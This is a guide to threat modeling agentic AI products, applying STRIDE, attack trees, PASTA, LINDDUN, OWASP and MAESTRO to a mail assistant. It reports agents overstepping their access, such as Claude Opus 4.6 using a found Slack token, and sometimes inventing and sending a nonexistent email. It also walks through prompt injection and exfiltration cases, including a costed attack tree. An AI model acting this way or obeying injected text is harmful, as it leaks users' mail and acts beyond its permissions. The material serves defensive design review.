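# Threat Modeling Agentic Products Before Launch

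## What threat modeling is and what makes an agentic product different

Threat modeling is a structured way to examine a system's design, list what could go wrong, decide what to do about it and check the result. Software companies have practised it since the late 1990s, mostly on products whose behaviour their engineers wrote in code. In an agentic product, a language model plans steps and acts through tools instead of only returning text. The model determines when and how to use the tools the engineers have chosen.

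By April 2023 the developer Justin Alvey had shown a prototype of an agentic product, a phone assistant that took spoken instructions, searched Alvey's email and sent replies. In *Prompt injection*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) asked what would happen if a stranger's email told the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an outside address and then delete them. Willison concluded that nothing in the default design would stop the assistant from complying. Willison had seen only a video and an extract from the assistant's prompt, but needed to know only that the assistant read text written by strangers, that it could send mail, and that a language model receives its instructions and the mail as one run of text.

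Almost three years later, a similar attack worked on a commercial product. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison (2026) described an attack on the AI assistant in Superhuman, a mail application. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted email caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google form. The assistant sent the data through an image request, a route the 2023 post had also described. Superhuman's team could therefore have known before release that an untrusted email could manipulate the assistant and that image requests could leak data. It could more easily have missed that Google Forms stores data sent in such a request, which made this leak possible.

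A threat is something that could go wrong, such as a stranger's email causing the mail assistant to forward private mail. Shostack notes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that security engineers also use the word for the attacker. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone ever does. In this example, it is that the assistant sends mail without asking the user. An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised action occurred, so it begins when the mail leaves the account. Willison's post on Superhuman establishes a vulnerability, but it names no customer whose mail an attacker took.

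A data flow diagram shows a system's users, processes and data stores, and the data that moves between them. In the mail assistant's diagram, the user and everyone who writes to the user are outside the system, the model and the code around it are processes, and the mailbox is a data store. Adam Shostack, who ran threat modeling at Microsoft, said a typical diagram there had between 10 and 150 elements. A trust boundary is a line on the diagram that marks where data passes between parts the team trusts to different degrees. One runs between outside senders and the mailbox. An ordinary mail program only displays a stranger's words, but the assistant passes them to a model that can send mail, so the team has to draw a second boundary between the mailbox and the model. The mailbox is an awkward case because it holds both the user's secrets and the attacker's text. In *The lethal trifecta for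 AI agents*, Willison finds the same overlap in many tools.

### The four questions

Most current threat modeling follows four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) traces them through several versions between 2006 and 2014.

- *What are we working on?* The team draws the assistant, its tools and its data. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps attention on the part that the team is already changing, where a fix is cheapest.
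- *What can go wrong?* A hostile email triggers a forward, or the assistant misreads a request and replies to the wrong person. Shostack keeps the wording plain so that people without security training can answer.
- *What are we going to do about it?* A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Showing the user every message before it goes out is a mitigation, and removing the send function eliminates the risk. Willison suggested the first of these in 2023 and warned that an attacker could still trick the user into clicking a link that carries data away.
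- *Did we do a good job?* The team checks that the drawing matches the product and that every threat has a response. Later it can look at whether attack tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, softens the wording to a "good enough" job.

The main argument for asking early is that changes take more work later. Shostack compares it to measuring before cutting, because once other software depends on an interface, changing it forces changes elsewhere. The comparison is plausible, but Shostack gives no figures to support it.

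Practitioners disagree about what threat modeling covers. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) reports interviews with 13 people at seven organisations, who shared no common definition. Some started from likely attackers, others from the assets to protect or from ways to abuse a feature. In research papers, a "threat model" is usually a set of assumptions about the adversary. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists these as who the attackers are, what they want, what they can access and what the system trusts. Those assumptions help answer the second question but not the other three.

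### Other reviews, and the launch gate

A security review is any examination of a product's security before release. Threat modeling is one form, and it works from the design, so it can start before any code exists. In a code review, trained developers read the source for errors. Attack testing, also called penetration testing or red teaming, runs attacks against a working product. A privacy review examines whether the product should collect, keep or share personal data, even when everything works and nobody attacks. An assistant that stored a permanent copy of every message it summarised could pass every attack test and still fail a privacy review. Microsoft's process guidance therefore lists privacy separately from security, with the same three headings for each: by design, by default and in deployment.

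These reviews catch different faults. A code reviewer may find the mail assistant's sending function correct, because the fault is that nobody designed a confirmation step. An attack tester would probably notice the missing step, but only after the team had built the product without it.

Reviewers also have more to read and watch when a product is agentic. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a method for auditing agents before deployment, assumes that the auditor can read the prompts, tool definitions, permission settings and guardrails as well as the source code, and can run the agent in a controlled environment. Reviewers need to check the agent's actions as well as its answers. In the experiments of *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent could write an accurate summary while one of its network tools did harm, so a tester who read only the summary would have passed the agent.

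A launch gate is a rule that a product may not ship until it has passed a named review or a named person has accepted the risk. Microsoft's Final Security Review is an early example. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how a central team, independent of the developers, examined the software two to six months before completion and judged whether it was secure enough to release to customers. If the review found a pattern of vulnerabilities, the product team was supposed to fix them and also return to the earlier phase that should have caught them, to address the root causes. The same reasoning led Microsoft's security team to rank threat modeling as the most important part of the process and to treat penetration testing as a gauge of readiness. The paper presents that ranking as the team's opinion and gives no measurements to support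 it.

### Where the practice came from

Microsoft first wrote down its threat modeling method in 1999, in an internal paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg called "The threats to our products". STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, is part of this work. Others call threat modeling architectural risk analysis, a term for which Sion and colleagues cite the software security author Gary McGraw. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison course text (2025), Bill Gates announced the Trustworthy Computing initiative in an email to all Microsoft employees in January 2002. Product teams went through "security pushes", which were short, intense rounds of threat modeling, code review and testing. The company turned these into a standing process, the Security Development Lifecycle, which Microsoft's *Sharing Security for Developers Industrywide* (2008) dates to 2004. According to Lipner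 and Howard, the process was becoming mandatory for software that handled personal or sensitive information, that organisations would use, or that connected to a network, though stand-alone games for very young children could be exempt. A mail assistant would have met all three conditions.

### How an agent works

An agent consists of a language model, written instructions, tools, memory and a program that runs the model in a loop. The model only produces text. The program recognises some of that text as a request to use a tool, runs the tool and adds the result to what the model reads next.

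Shahriar and colleagues divide the loop into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell everyone who wrote about Friday's meeting that it has moved to Monday. The model receives the request and the developer's instructions (perception), and the program fetches anything relevant from memory, such as how the user likes to sign off (retrieval). The model works out what the request involves and breaks it into searching, reading and replying (reasoning and planning). It then chooses to search the user's mail (action selection), and the program runs the search (execution). The messages come back as text for the model to read (observation), so the words of everyone who wrote about the meeting become input to the assistant's next decision. The model may check its own work (reflection)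 before the cycle starts again. Simple agents skip some of these stages.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three differences between the security of agents and that of chatbots. Agents hold delegated authority, so a bad output can become a sent email or a payment. They keep state, so something planted in memory today can influence a task next week. And they work in environments that outsiders can write to. Agents are also harder to diagram. A data flow diagram can show every tool, but not the order in which the model will call them, because that order isn't decided until the agent runs.

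How much this matters depends on how much the agent is allowed to do on its own. Shahriar and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy, from a system that only makes recommendations to one that plans and acts from end to end with little or no human involvement. The same model can be used at either extreme, and the team sets the level in the product's design. For example, a mail assistant that needs approval for each outgoing message is a level below one that sends messages without approval.

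### Prompt injection and emergent tool use

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or message, and the agent follows that text as an instruction. Developers can label which words come from the user and which from a stranger, and train the model to respect the labels. But nothing enforces the labels the way an operating system enforces a file permission.

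OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack from the company's own testing. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser and let it rehearse each attack in a simulator. One attack put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. OpenAI retrained the agent against attacks found this way, but said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A more robust model makes a successful injection less likely, but the team still has to decide what the assistant can reach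 when one works.

Emergent tool use is when an agent uses or combines tools in ways that no designer specified, and it can happen without an attacker. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model's testing, describes a case from inside the company. The model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for doing so. It found an access token for the messaging service Slack on the computer where it was running, and used it to ask a Slack bot its question in a public channel, from its user's account. Anthropic had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that machine. A threat model that listed only the agent's official tools would have missed this, because the agent could use anything the computer and its stored credentials could reach. In a separate test, the same model was asked to forward an email that did not exist,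 and it sometimes invented one and sent it, a threat that belongs in the threat model for any mail assistant.

Agents also get work done by improvising, so forbidding all improvisation would be a poor answer. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking a coding agent about a stray scrollbar. While he was away, the agent devised its own way of taking screenshots, edited the application's templates and wrote a small web server to collect measurements. Nobody had asked for any of this, and it led to a two-line fix. Willison worried about how far the same resourcefulness would go if the agent were following an injected instruction.

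Researchers have studied problems with what an agent takes in far more than problems with what it does. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds dealt with the agent's inputs, including prompt injection, and only four (4.7%) dealt with its actions, such as tool misuse and escape from a restricted environment. A team asking what can go wrong will find plenty of published work on cases like the resignation letter, but much less on cases like the Slack token.

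### Three claims about what review achieves

People who say that early review works may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the next.

The most modest claim is that review finds threats. An experimenter can test it by giving analysts a design and comparing their lists of threats with a reference list. Even this is hard, because someone has to decide what belongs on the reference list, and Microsoft engineers wrote in the company's *Threat Modeling* that the field had no well-established measures of quality.

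A stronger claim is that review reduces vulnerabilities in the product that ships. That requires somebody to act on the findings. Lipner and Howard say that a company that drew up threat models and did nothing about them would gain nothing. They also note that the benefit is hard to measure, because a good threat model prevents some flaws from ever existing, and no bug count includes those. Counts of discovered vulnerabilities also depend on how hard outsiders are looking, which can change from one release to the next.

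The claim that matters most to users is that review reduces incidents. Having fewer vulnerabilities may not reduce incidents, because attackers look for the weaknesses that remain. Willison argued that if a filter stops 95% of injections, an attacker will search for the other 5% and probably share what works. A mail assistant with a serious flaw may also go unharmed for years because nobody tries to attack it, or because it can access too little to make an attack worthwhile. Showing that review reduces incidents would require comparing incidents at similar products with and without a review, with similar numbers of users and similar attention from attackers.

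## How the established methods derive threats from a design

Of the four questions, a team most needs a method to answer "What can go wrong?" People who only brainstorm will list the threats they know and happen to remember, so Microsoft recommended a more systematic procedure for high-risk components. Depending on the method, the team may work through a diagram of the system or start from an attacker's goal or whatever the organisation most needs to protect.

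### STRIDE

STRIDE is named for the initials of its six kinds of threat, which the table below defines. *Threat Modeling: A Summary of Available Methods* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a Software Engineering Institute survey of twelve methods, describes it as the most mature. The common version, STRIDE per element, goes through a diagram of the system one element at a time. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) divides the work into four steps: drawing the system, matching its elements to the six kinds of threat, using threat trees to find concrete attacks, and documenting those attacks.

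The team first draws a data flow diagram and writes down its security assumptions, such as whether users must log in and whether an attacker can listen to network traffic. Under Microsoft's rules of thumb, every data store needs a reader and a writer, and a process has to carry the data because a person can't write directly to a disk. Microsoft's worked example is a system that collects accounting files from a sales force. Its first draft breaks the first rule because it shows sales data going into an analysis database but nobody reading it. The customer had never mentioned the readers, but a security analysis has to include them.

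Under these rules, a small diagram of the mail assistant has two external entities (the user and outside correspondents), two processes (the mail server and the assistant), one data store (the mailbox) and seven data flows, counting each double-headed arrow as two.

```
correspondents <--> mail server --> mailbox --> assistant <--> user
                         ^                          |
                         +--------------------------+
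```

In the second step, the team looks up each element in a table.

| Threat | Property at risk | External entity | Process | Data flow | Data store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone or something else | Authentication | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Tampering: changing data or code without permission | Integrity | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Repudiation: denying an action | Non-repudiation | ✓ | ✓ | | Logs only |
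| Information disclosure: exposing data to the wrong people | Confidentiality | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Denial of service: making something unavailable | Availability | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Elevation of privilege: doing something without the right to do it | Authorisation | | ✓ | | |

An external entity has two possible threats, a process has six, and a data flow or an ordinary data store has three. The mail assistant's diagram therefore gives (2 × 2) + (2 × 6) + (7 × 3) + (1 × 3) = 40 threats to consider, and 21 of them come from the flows. If the team lets the assistant load images from the web, the diagram gains one external entity and two flows, and the total rises to 48. The total grows much faster in designs with many connections. If each of *n* components can send data to every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1) flows and three times as many flow threats, which is 60 for five components and 270 for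 ten.

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 of these threats in a very small diagram and says that most or many of them aren't meaningful. For example, one program posing as another doesn't matter if the component serves all callers the same way. The table only prompts the team to think about threats, and the useful work is judging whether each one matters.

That judgement can also go wrong. The new image request has an information disclosure threat, and the Superhuman leak used this kind of request. But in the sales example, Microsoft treats disclosure on a data flow as outsiders reading data in transit. A team that followed this reading would check that the request was encrypted, but not whether the attacker owned the server receiving it. Prompt injection also fits the table as an elevation of privilege in the assistant process, because a stranger gains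 the user's power to send mail, but someone still has to think of it.

Shostack traces the table to an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities by two Microsoft colleagues. He says it focuses on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he does not claim that it applies everywhere.

In the third step, the team uses threat trees, which break one kind of threat against one kind of element into more specific attacks. Microsoft's reference book has 12 trees. One includes a check for whether a data flow is protected against replay, in which someone sends a valid message a second time. In the sales example, the analysts used this check to find an attack they had overlooked, in which a salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice. The assumptions from the first step help the team decide which branches apply.

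*Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) expanded the set to 15. Each tree ends in a branch labelled "other", so it is complete only in a technical sense. The trees stop at an attacker's first success, because following every consequence would make them unmanageable. With an agent, the harm often comes from those consequences. For example, a hostile email does nothing until the assistant acts on it.

STRIDE sets no format for the fourth step, recording the threats. Scandariato and colleagues used misuse cases, which are structured descriptions of an attack with a section on how to prevent or detect it. Shostack recommends recording threats as bugs and countermeasures as features, since developers already know how to handle both.

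Microsoft acknowledged that checking elements one at a time can miss threats. Components that are each safe from spoofing may not be safe once they are joined, and threats often appear only when someone combines systems in a way that breaks their original assumptions. A variant, STRIDE per interaction, examines a sender, a flow and a receiver together. This catches some of these problems but can still miss a chain of interactions that each look harmless.

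### Ranking at the end or choosing assets first

Teams using STRIDE usually rank threats after finding them, so they may spend hours on threats they later discard. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) compares this with eSTRIDE, an extended version that sets priorities first. The paper's example is an app that lets a truck driver download new software and install it on one of the vehicle's control units.

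An eSTRIDE team starts with an ordinary data flow diagram. It then identifies the assets and gives the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each a high, medium or low priority. In the truck example, the software's integrity has high priority because a malicious update could be dangerous, while its confidentiality and availability have low priority because a leaked or delayed update matters less. The team marks where each important asset starts and ends, what kind of channel carries it, and which protections the team assumes are in place.

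The team then follows the software from the central store to the control unit and skips threats that don't affect the software's integrity. It drops information disclosure and denial of service but keeps spoofing and elevation of privilege, because either could lead to a malicious update. If the team assumes that the connection between the central systems and the app is already secure and mutually authenticated, it can also skip the threat of someone posing as the download service, but it still has to consider a fake control unit or a fake wireless adapter in the truck.

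For the mail assistant, a team that gave availability a low priority would drop denial of service from two processes, seven flows and one store, cutting the list from 40 threats to 30. This reduction depends on the assumption that serious threats lie along the paths of valuable assets. Tuma and colleagues state this assumption but did not test it. They found no evidence against it at two automotive companies, where teams using eSTRIDE found about twice as many high-priority threats as teams using STRIDE.

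The assumption looks weaker for an agent. Suppose the assistant can also read public web pages. A page has no secrets to protect, and the user may not care whether it is accurate, so a team that starts from valuable assets might never examine it. Yet the page could contain text that makes the assistant leak private mail. STRIDE would at least list the data flow from the page, though a tired team might reach it late or rank it low.

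### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, which is its root. Below it, the analyst writes the ways to reach that goal, then the ways to do each of those, until the steps are concrete enough to assess. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of those below an AND node. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, popularised the method, although Shostack, in *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, points to an earlier textbook by Ed Amoroso (1994).

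Here is a small tree for the mail assistant, with invented costs to the attacker and chances of success.

- **Read the user's private mail (OR)**
  - Log in as the user (OR)
    - Trick the user into typing the password on a fake page: $500, 5%
    - Steal the user's unlocked phone: $2,000, 10%
  - Make the assistant leak the mail (AND)
    - Get a hostile message into the mailbox: $10, 90%
    - Word it so that the model obeys: $200, 20%
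    - Get the data out (OR)
      - Have the assistant email it: $10, 50%
      - Have the assistant put it in an image request: $30, 80%
  - Bribe an employee of the mail company: $20,000, 2%

To find the cheapest attack, the analyst works upwards, taking the lowest cost at each OR node and adding the costs at each AND node. Getting the data out costs $10, so the leak costs $10 + $200 + $10 = $220. Logging in costs at least $500 and the bribe costs $20,000, so the leak is the cheapest attack on the whole system.

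Schneier also used trees to test countermeasures. Suppose the team makes the user approve every outgoing email, and getting an email out then costs the attacker $1,000 because they must also fool the user. The attacker can switch to the image request, which brings the cost of the leak to $240, so the approval screen adds only $20 to the cost of the cheapest attack. If the team also blocks image requests, the leak costs $1,210. The fake login page is then the cheapest attack, at $500, and more work on the assistant would not raise that minimum.

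To combine probabilities at an AND node, the analyst multiplies them, provided the steps are independent. At an OR node, the calculation depends on how many routes the attacker tries. If the attacker uses only the best route, the analyst takes the highest probability. The leak then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 14.4%, which is also the figure for the root. If the attacker tries both routes for getting the data out and they are independent, at least one works with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.2), or 90%, and the leak succeeds 16.2% of the time.

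Working upwards like this isn't always valid. Mauw and Oostdijk show in *Foundations of Attack Trees* that it is valid if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule and each rule lets an analyst combine values in any order. For costs, the first condition is that *x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*), which is always true. An analyst could therefore redraw the leak as two separate attacks, one by email and one by image request, and still get $220. Taking the best route also gives 14.4% either way.

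The rule for trying both routes fails this condition. If the leak is drawn as two separate attacks, with a 9% chance by email and a 14.4% chance by image request, the rule gives a combined chance of 22.1% instead of 16.2%. The results differ because both attacks depend on the delivery and wording of the same message, but the rule treats them as independent attempts. Mauw and Oostdijk describe a similar failure in calculating the cost of defending against every attack, where adding up the defences can count the cost of a single fix twice.

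Even the correct figure, 14.4%, applies to a single message, and an attacker can send many. If 20 attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be more than 95%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a close copy of a failed message will probably fail too, but a low chance per message still gives little assurance against repeated attempts.

The arithmetic can't reveal a missing branch. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, gives the example of freezing a safe with liquid nitrogen and hitting it with a hammer. An analyst who hadn't thought of this attack would have no sign that it was missing, because the tree doesn't show how many branches a node should have. Schneier suggested passing the tree to someone else for additions, possibly over several months. Shevchenko and colleagues add that trees are useful only when the analyst already understands the system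 and its security well.

### Center of Gravity

The Center of Gravity method comes from nineteenth-century military strategy. The analyst states a long-term objective, lists the assets that support it, and picks the one on which everything else depends. *The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught the method to staff who defend New York City's computer systems.

For the mail assistant, the objective might be to let users delegate their mail without losing control of what leaves their account. The pivotal asset would be the assistant itself. The analyst then lists its critical capabilities, the things it does, such as reading and sending mail. Its critical requirements are what it uses to do them, such as access to the account and instructions from the user. A critical vulnerability is a condition that stops one of those requirements from working well enough.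 An example would be that a stranger's text can pass for the user's instructions.

For each vulnerability, the analyst asks who or what could exploit it and what they would need. For example, a stranger would need the user's address, instructions that the model will follow, and a way to get data out. Finally, the analyst plans a defence that removes the vulnerability or denies the attacker one of those needs.

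The method covers accidents and insiders as well as outside attackers, so the plan could also deal with an assistant that misreads a request. Its focus on one asset helps an organisation that can't defend everything equally, but it can also lead the analyst to miss threats to anything outside the chain of dependence. If the company keeps old summaries on a server that the assistant no longer uses, stealing them wouldn't affect the assistant, so the analyst might never list the theft as a threat. A broadly worded objective reduces this risk.

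### PASTA

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, combines several of these techniques and ties them to business risk. Tony UcedaVélez developed it in 2012. Shevchenko and colleagues and University of Wisconsin-Madison's *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) describe seven stages:

1. Define the objectives, including business goals, legal requirements and the data that needs protection.
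2. Define the technical scope, including the software and outside services on which the product depends.
3. Break the application into parts, with a data flow diagram, user roles and entry points.
4. Analyse threats, using reports of real attacks and records of past security events.
5. Look for vulnerabilities in the design and the code, and test for them.
6. Model attacks, using attack trees to connect the threats to the vulnerabilities.
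7. Analyse the risk to the business, choose countermeasures and assess what risk remains.

PASTA brings managers and operations staff into decisions that engineers might otherwise make alone. GitLab's security handbook uses a slightly modified version. PASTA takes a lot of work, and a team can't finish it from a design alone because the fifth stage examines the implementation. A team that wants early answers can complete the first four stages from the design and the rest once it has code.

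The fourth stage focuses on known threats, such as leaks through image requests. According to the Wisconsin text, this approach will not address new threats that arise from a product's unusual design unless the team extends the analysis to look for them.

### LINDDUN for privacy

LINDDUN applies a similar procedure to STRIDE's, but to privacy. The team draws a data flow diagram, maps seven categories of threat onto its elements, and uses threat trees to find scenarios in which each could occur. Three further steps deal with solutions. In the version that Shevchenko and colleagues describe, the categories are:

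- linkability: someone can tell that two pieces of data concern the same person
- identifiability: someone can tell who that person is
- non-repudiation: a person can't deny having done something
- detectability: someone can tell that a piece of data exists, even without reading it
- disclosure of information
- unawareness: people don't know what happens to their data
- non-compliance with law or policy

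STRIDE tries to protect non-repudiation, while LINDDUN treats it as a threat. A permanent log of every instruction to the mail assistant would help the company show that a user had asked for a message to be sent, but it would also leave the user unable to deny having written to, say, a union organiser or a clinic. Neither method determines how long to keep the log, but a team that uses only STRIDE may not notice this trade-off.

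LINDDUN takes a lot of work, and its list of threats grows quickly with the size of the system. Shevchenko and colleagues cite a finding that the method is less effective when its threats are so general that they apply almost everywhere. Because LINDDUN concentrates on personal data, a team could complete it and still miss an attack that makes the assistant send a false message containing no personal data. Privacy analysis also raises the question of which parts of a system to examine together. *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, by Sion, Wuyts and colleagues, contrasts analyzing single elements with analyzing interactions.

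### What the methods assume

All of these methods need a list of what the system contains, whether that is a diagram, a set of assets or the analyst's knowledge of possible attacks. A part that nobody lists gets no analysis. VerSprite's *PASTA Threat Modeling Service* summarizes the reasoning for PASTA's second stage as "You can’t protect what you don’t know". A careful team can usually find most of the parts of ordinary software. But the Slack token that Claude Opus 4.6 found became part of the system only because the model searched for a way to ask its question.

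The methods also assume that data moves as the design describes. Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, what does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* says that any data flow diagram has "a static set of threats", and the company's article on STRIDE per element adds the condition that the diagram is accurate and the design does not change. In 2008, Shostack listed comparing models with code as an open problem. In conventional software, the code at least fixes which flows are possible, and a team can update its diagram when a developer changes them. But an agent can pass data from any tool it can read to any tool it can write to, so a complete diagram would have to show every such path, including those nobody intends the agent to use.

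Finally, the diagram-based methods assume the attacker is outside a boundary that the team can draw. In its sales example, Microsoft gives less attention to flows that stay inside that boundary. Attack trees and Center of Gravity are more flexible, since an analyst can add a bribed employee or a careless user. But even these methods describe an insider as a particular person or component with a motive or a weakness. The mail assistant starts by following the user's request, but a few seconds later, after reading a stranger's email, it may be following the stranger's instructions. Its process, permissions and place on the diagram are unchanged.

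## How threat modeling is being adapted to agents that choose their own tools

A reviewer can trace the data flows of ordinary software through its code, but an agent's model picks each tool call while the agent is running. *Every Component Passed Review*, a set of slides from the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, describes an agent in which every part passes its own review. A filter checks the documents the agent fetches, access controls protect the model, and the tools check permissions. An attacker can still succeed by steering the agent over several turns of its loop.

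### How many sequences a review would have to cover

When an agent can make many calls with many tools, no team can check every possible sequence. An agent with *n* tools that makes *k* calls can choose among *n*ᵏ sequences, so 10 tools allow 100,000 sequences of five calls and 10 billion sequences of ten. These figures are too low because they ignore what the agent puts into each call. For example, sending a message to a colleague and sending it to a stranger count as the same step.

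Most of the sequences are harmless, though, and the harmful ones tend to share a cause. Suppose one of the mail assistant's 10 tools reads private mail and another sends data outside the account. Mail can leak only if the assistant uses the first tool and later uses the second. Of the 100,000 sequences, 59,049 never read mail and another 32,805 read it but send nothing afterwards. The remaining 8,146 could leak mail, and requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything after reading private mail covers them all. If an assistant has four reading tools and three sending tools, there are 12 pairs of reading and sending tools to examine, however many calls it makes.

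Access rights further limit what the team has to consider. If the assistant's credentials give it access to one mailbox and no payment service, it can't read another user's mail or spend money, whatever sequence of calls it makes. The team can therefore ask what the assistant could reach with all its credentials, without predicting which calls it will make.

This reasoning has limits. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), guidance from a non-profit security organisation, warns that an agent can get around restrictions on individual tools by combining the tools, for example by fetching sensitive data with one and putting it in a response that users can see. The team also has to know all the agent's access rights, including stray credentials such as the Slack token that Claude Opus 4.6 found. Some failures happen within the agent's permissions, as when an assistant moves a meeting and tells only half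 the guests.

A team can't list every sequence of tool calls an agent might make, but it can still review the agent by listing something else. The published methods differ mainly in what the team lists.

### OWASP's list of agentic threats

OWASP lists 17 threats and provides six questions to help a team find the ones that apply.

| Question about the agent | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
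|---|---|
| Does it decide for itself which steps to take? | Goal manipulation; misaligned and deceptive behaviour; untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning; cascading hallucinations, in which one false statement leads to others |
| Does it act through tools or other systems? | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; resource overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of agent protocols; supply-chain compromise |
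| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing |
| Does it need people in order to work? | Overwhelming the human reviewer; manipulating the user |
| Does it consist of several interacting agents? | Poisoned communication; human attacks on the group of agents; rogue agents |

For a mail assistant that remembers preferences, logs in to an account and asks for approval, the answer to the first five questions is yes, which leaves 14 of the 17 threats to consider. The questions therefore rule out little for a typical single agent, and they work better as reminders of threats such as memory poisoning. In OWASP's example, a hostile message plants an instruction in an office assistant's memory, and the assistant leaks data every time the user returns. A team that examined one conversation at a time could miss this.

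OWASP deliberately follows no particular method, arguing that methods can deter newcomers, and recommends that each team choose one that suits its organisation. The team still has to decide which threats matter most and deal with overlaps between them. In the office example, prompt injection appears under tool misuse, goal manipulation, identity spoofing and several other headings, so a long list of threats may need only a few fixes.

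OWASP is inconsistent about whether misaligned behaviour requires an attacker. According to its main table, such behaviour can arise without direct malicious input, but its longer description attributes the behaviour to attackers, and the office example is a prompt injection. A team that relied on the example alone could overlook an assistant that causes harm without being attacked.

The document reports no trial in which analysts used the list, but researchers have tried some of the listed attacks. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had attacked agents and published code or other materials. Those 22 concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. They had less coverage of groups of agents, the people who work with agents, and attacks that unfold slowly.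 A team considering rogue agents or overwhelmed reviewers therefore has less test evidence to use, though Baek and colleagues caution that studies outside their selection may fill some of the gaps.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025) proposed MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A team using it divides the agent and its surroundings into seven layers, looks for threats in each, and then considers how a problem in one layer could affect another. The table applies the layers to the mail assistant.

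| Layer | In the mail assistant | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Hostile text steers its decisions |
| 2. Data operations | The mailbox and the assistant's memory | Someone plants false information |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The program that runs the loop | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers | An attacker moves from one server to another |
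| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and monitoring | Logs expose private mail |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls and AI security tools | An attacker evades the tool that screens messages |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, outside services and other agents | A fake service poses as a real one |

The layers direct attention to parts that a small data flow diagram often omits. For instance, the mail assistant's diagram had no logs, although logs of the agent's work would contain copies of users' mail.

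Analysts still have to decide where each threat belongs. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) used MAESTRO on a prototype agent that monitors a computer network, but their table of threats uses labels such as "perception" and "planning", which are not among MAESTRO's seven layers. Such differences make it hard to compare two teams' results. The researchers confirmed two attacks on the prototype. Replayed network traffic slowed it down, and a tampered log file corrupted its memory. They didn't try another method on the same agent, so it is unclear whether MAESTRO finds more than STRIDE would.

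*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) compares MAESTRO and STRIDE more directly, using the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The researchers used MAESTRO to compile a catalogue of 48 threats. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which generates STRIDE threats with a language model, once on each of five ways of deploying the protocol, producing 124 threat scenarios. A second language model compared these scenarios with the catalogue. After the researchers corrected one of its verdicts, 19 of the 48 threats had a full match, 13 had a partial match and 16 had none. Every STRIDE-GPT scenario corresponded to something already in the catalogue.

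That result is weaker evidence for MAESTRO than it first appears. The MAESTRO catalogue served as the answer key, so STRIDE-GPT could match it or add to it but could not show that it contained mistakes. The researchers had built the catalogue through a long analysis, while the tool had one attempt per deployment and no human analyst. They checked every proposed match by hand but did not check the "no match" verdicts. Two outside specialists later confirmed that the 16 unmatched threats were real and distinct but did not look for them in STRIDE-GPT's output, so the tool may have missed fewer than 16. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that an automated STRIDE analysis can cover about two thirds of a specialist catalogue, often without product-specific details.

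### ASTRIDE's added category

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, called A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and attacks on the model's reasoning. If a team applies the category only to processes that contain a model, the mail assistant's list grows from 40 threats to 41. Adding that entry takes little effort and makes sure someone asks about prompt injection. But the one entry covers four quite different problems, and the team still has to work out how a hostile message could lead to a leak.

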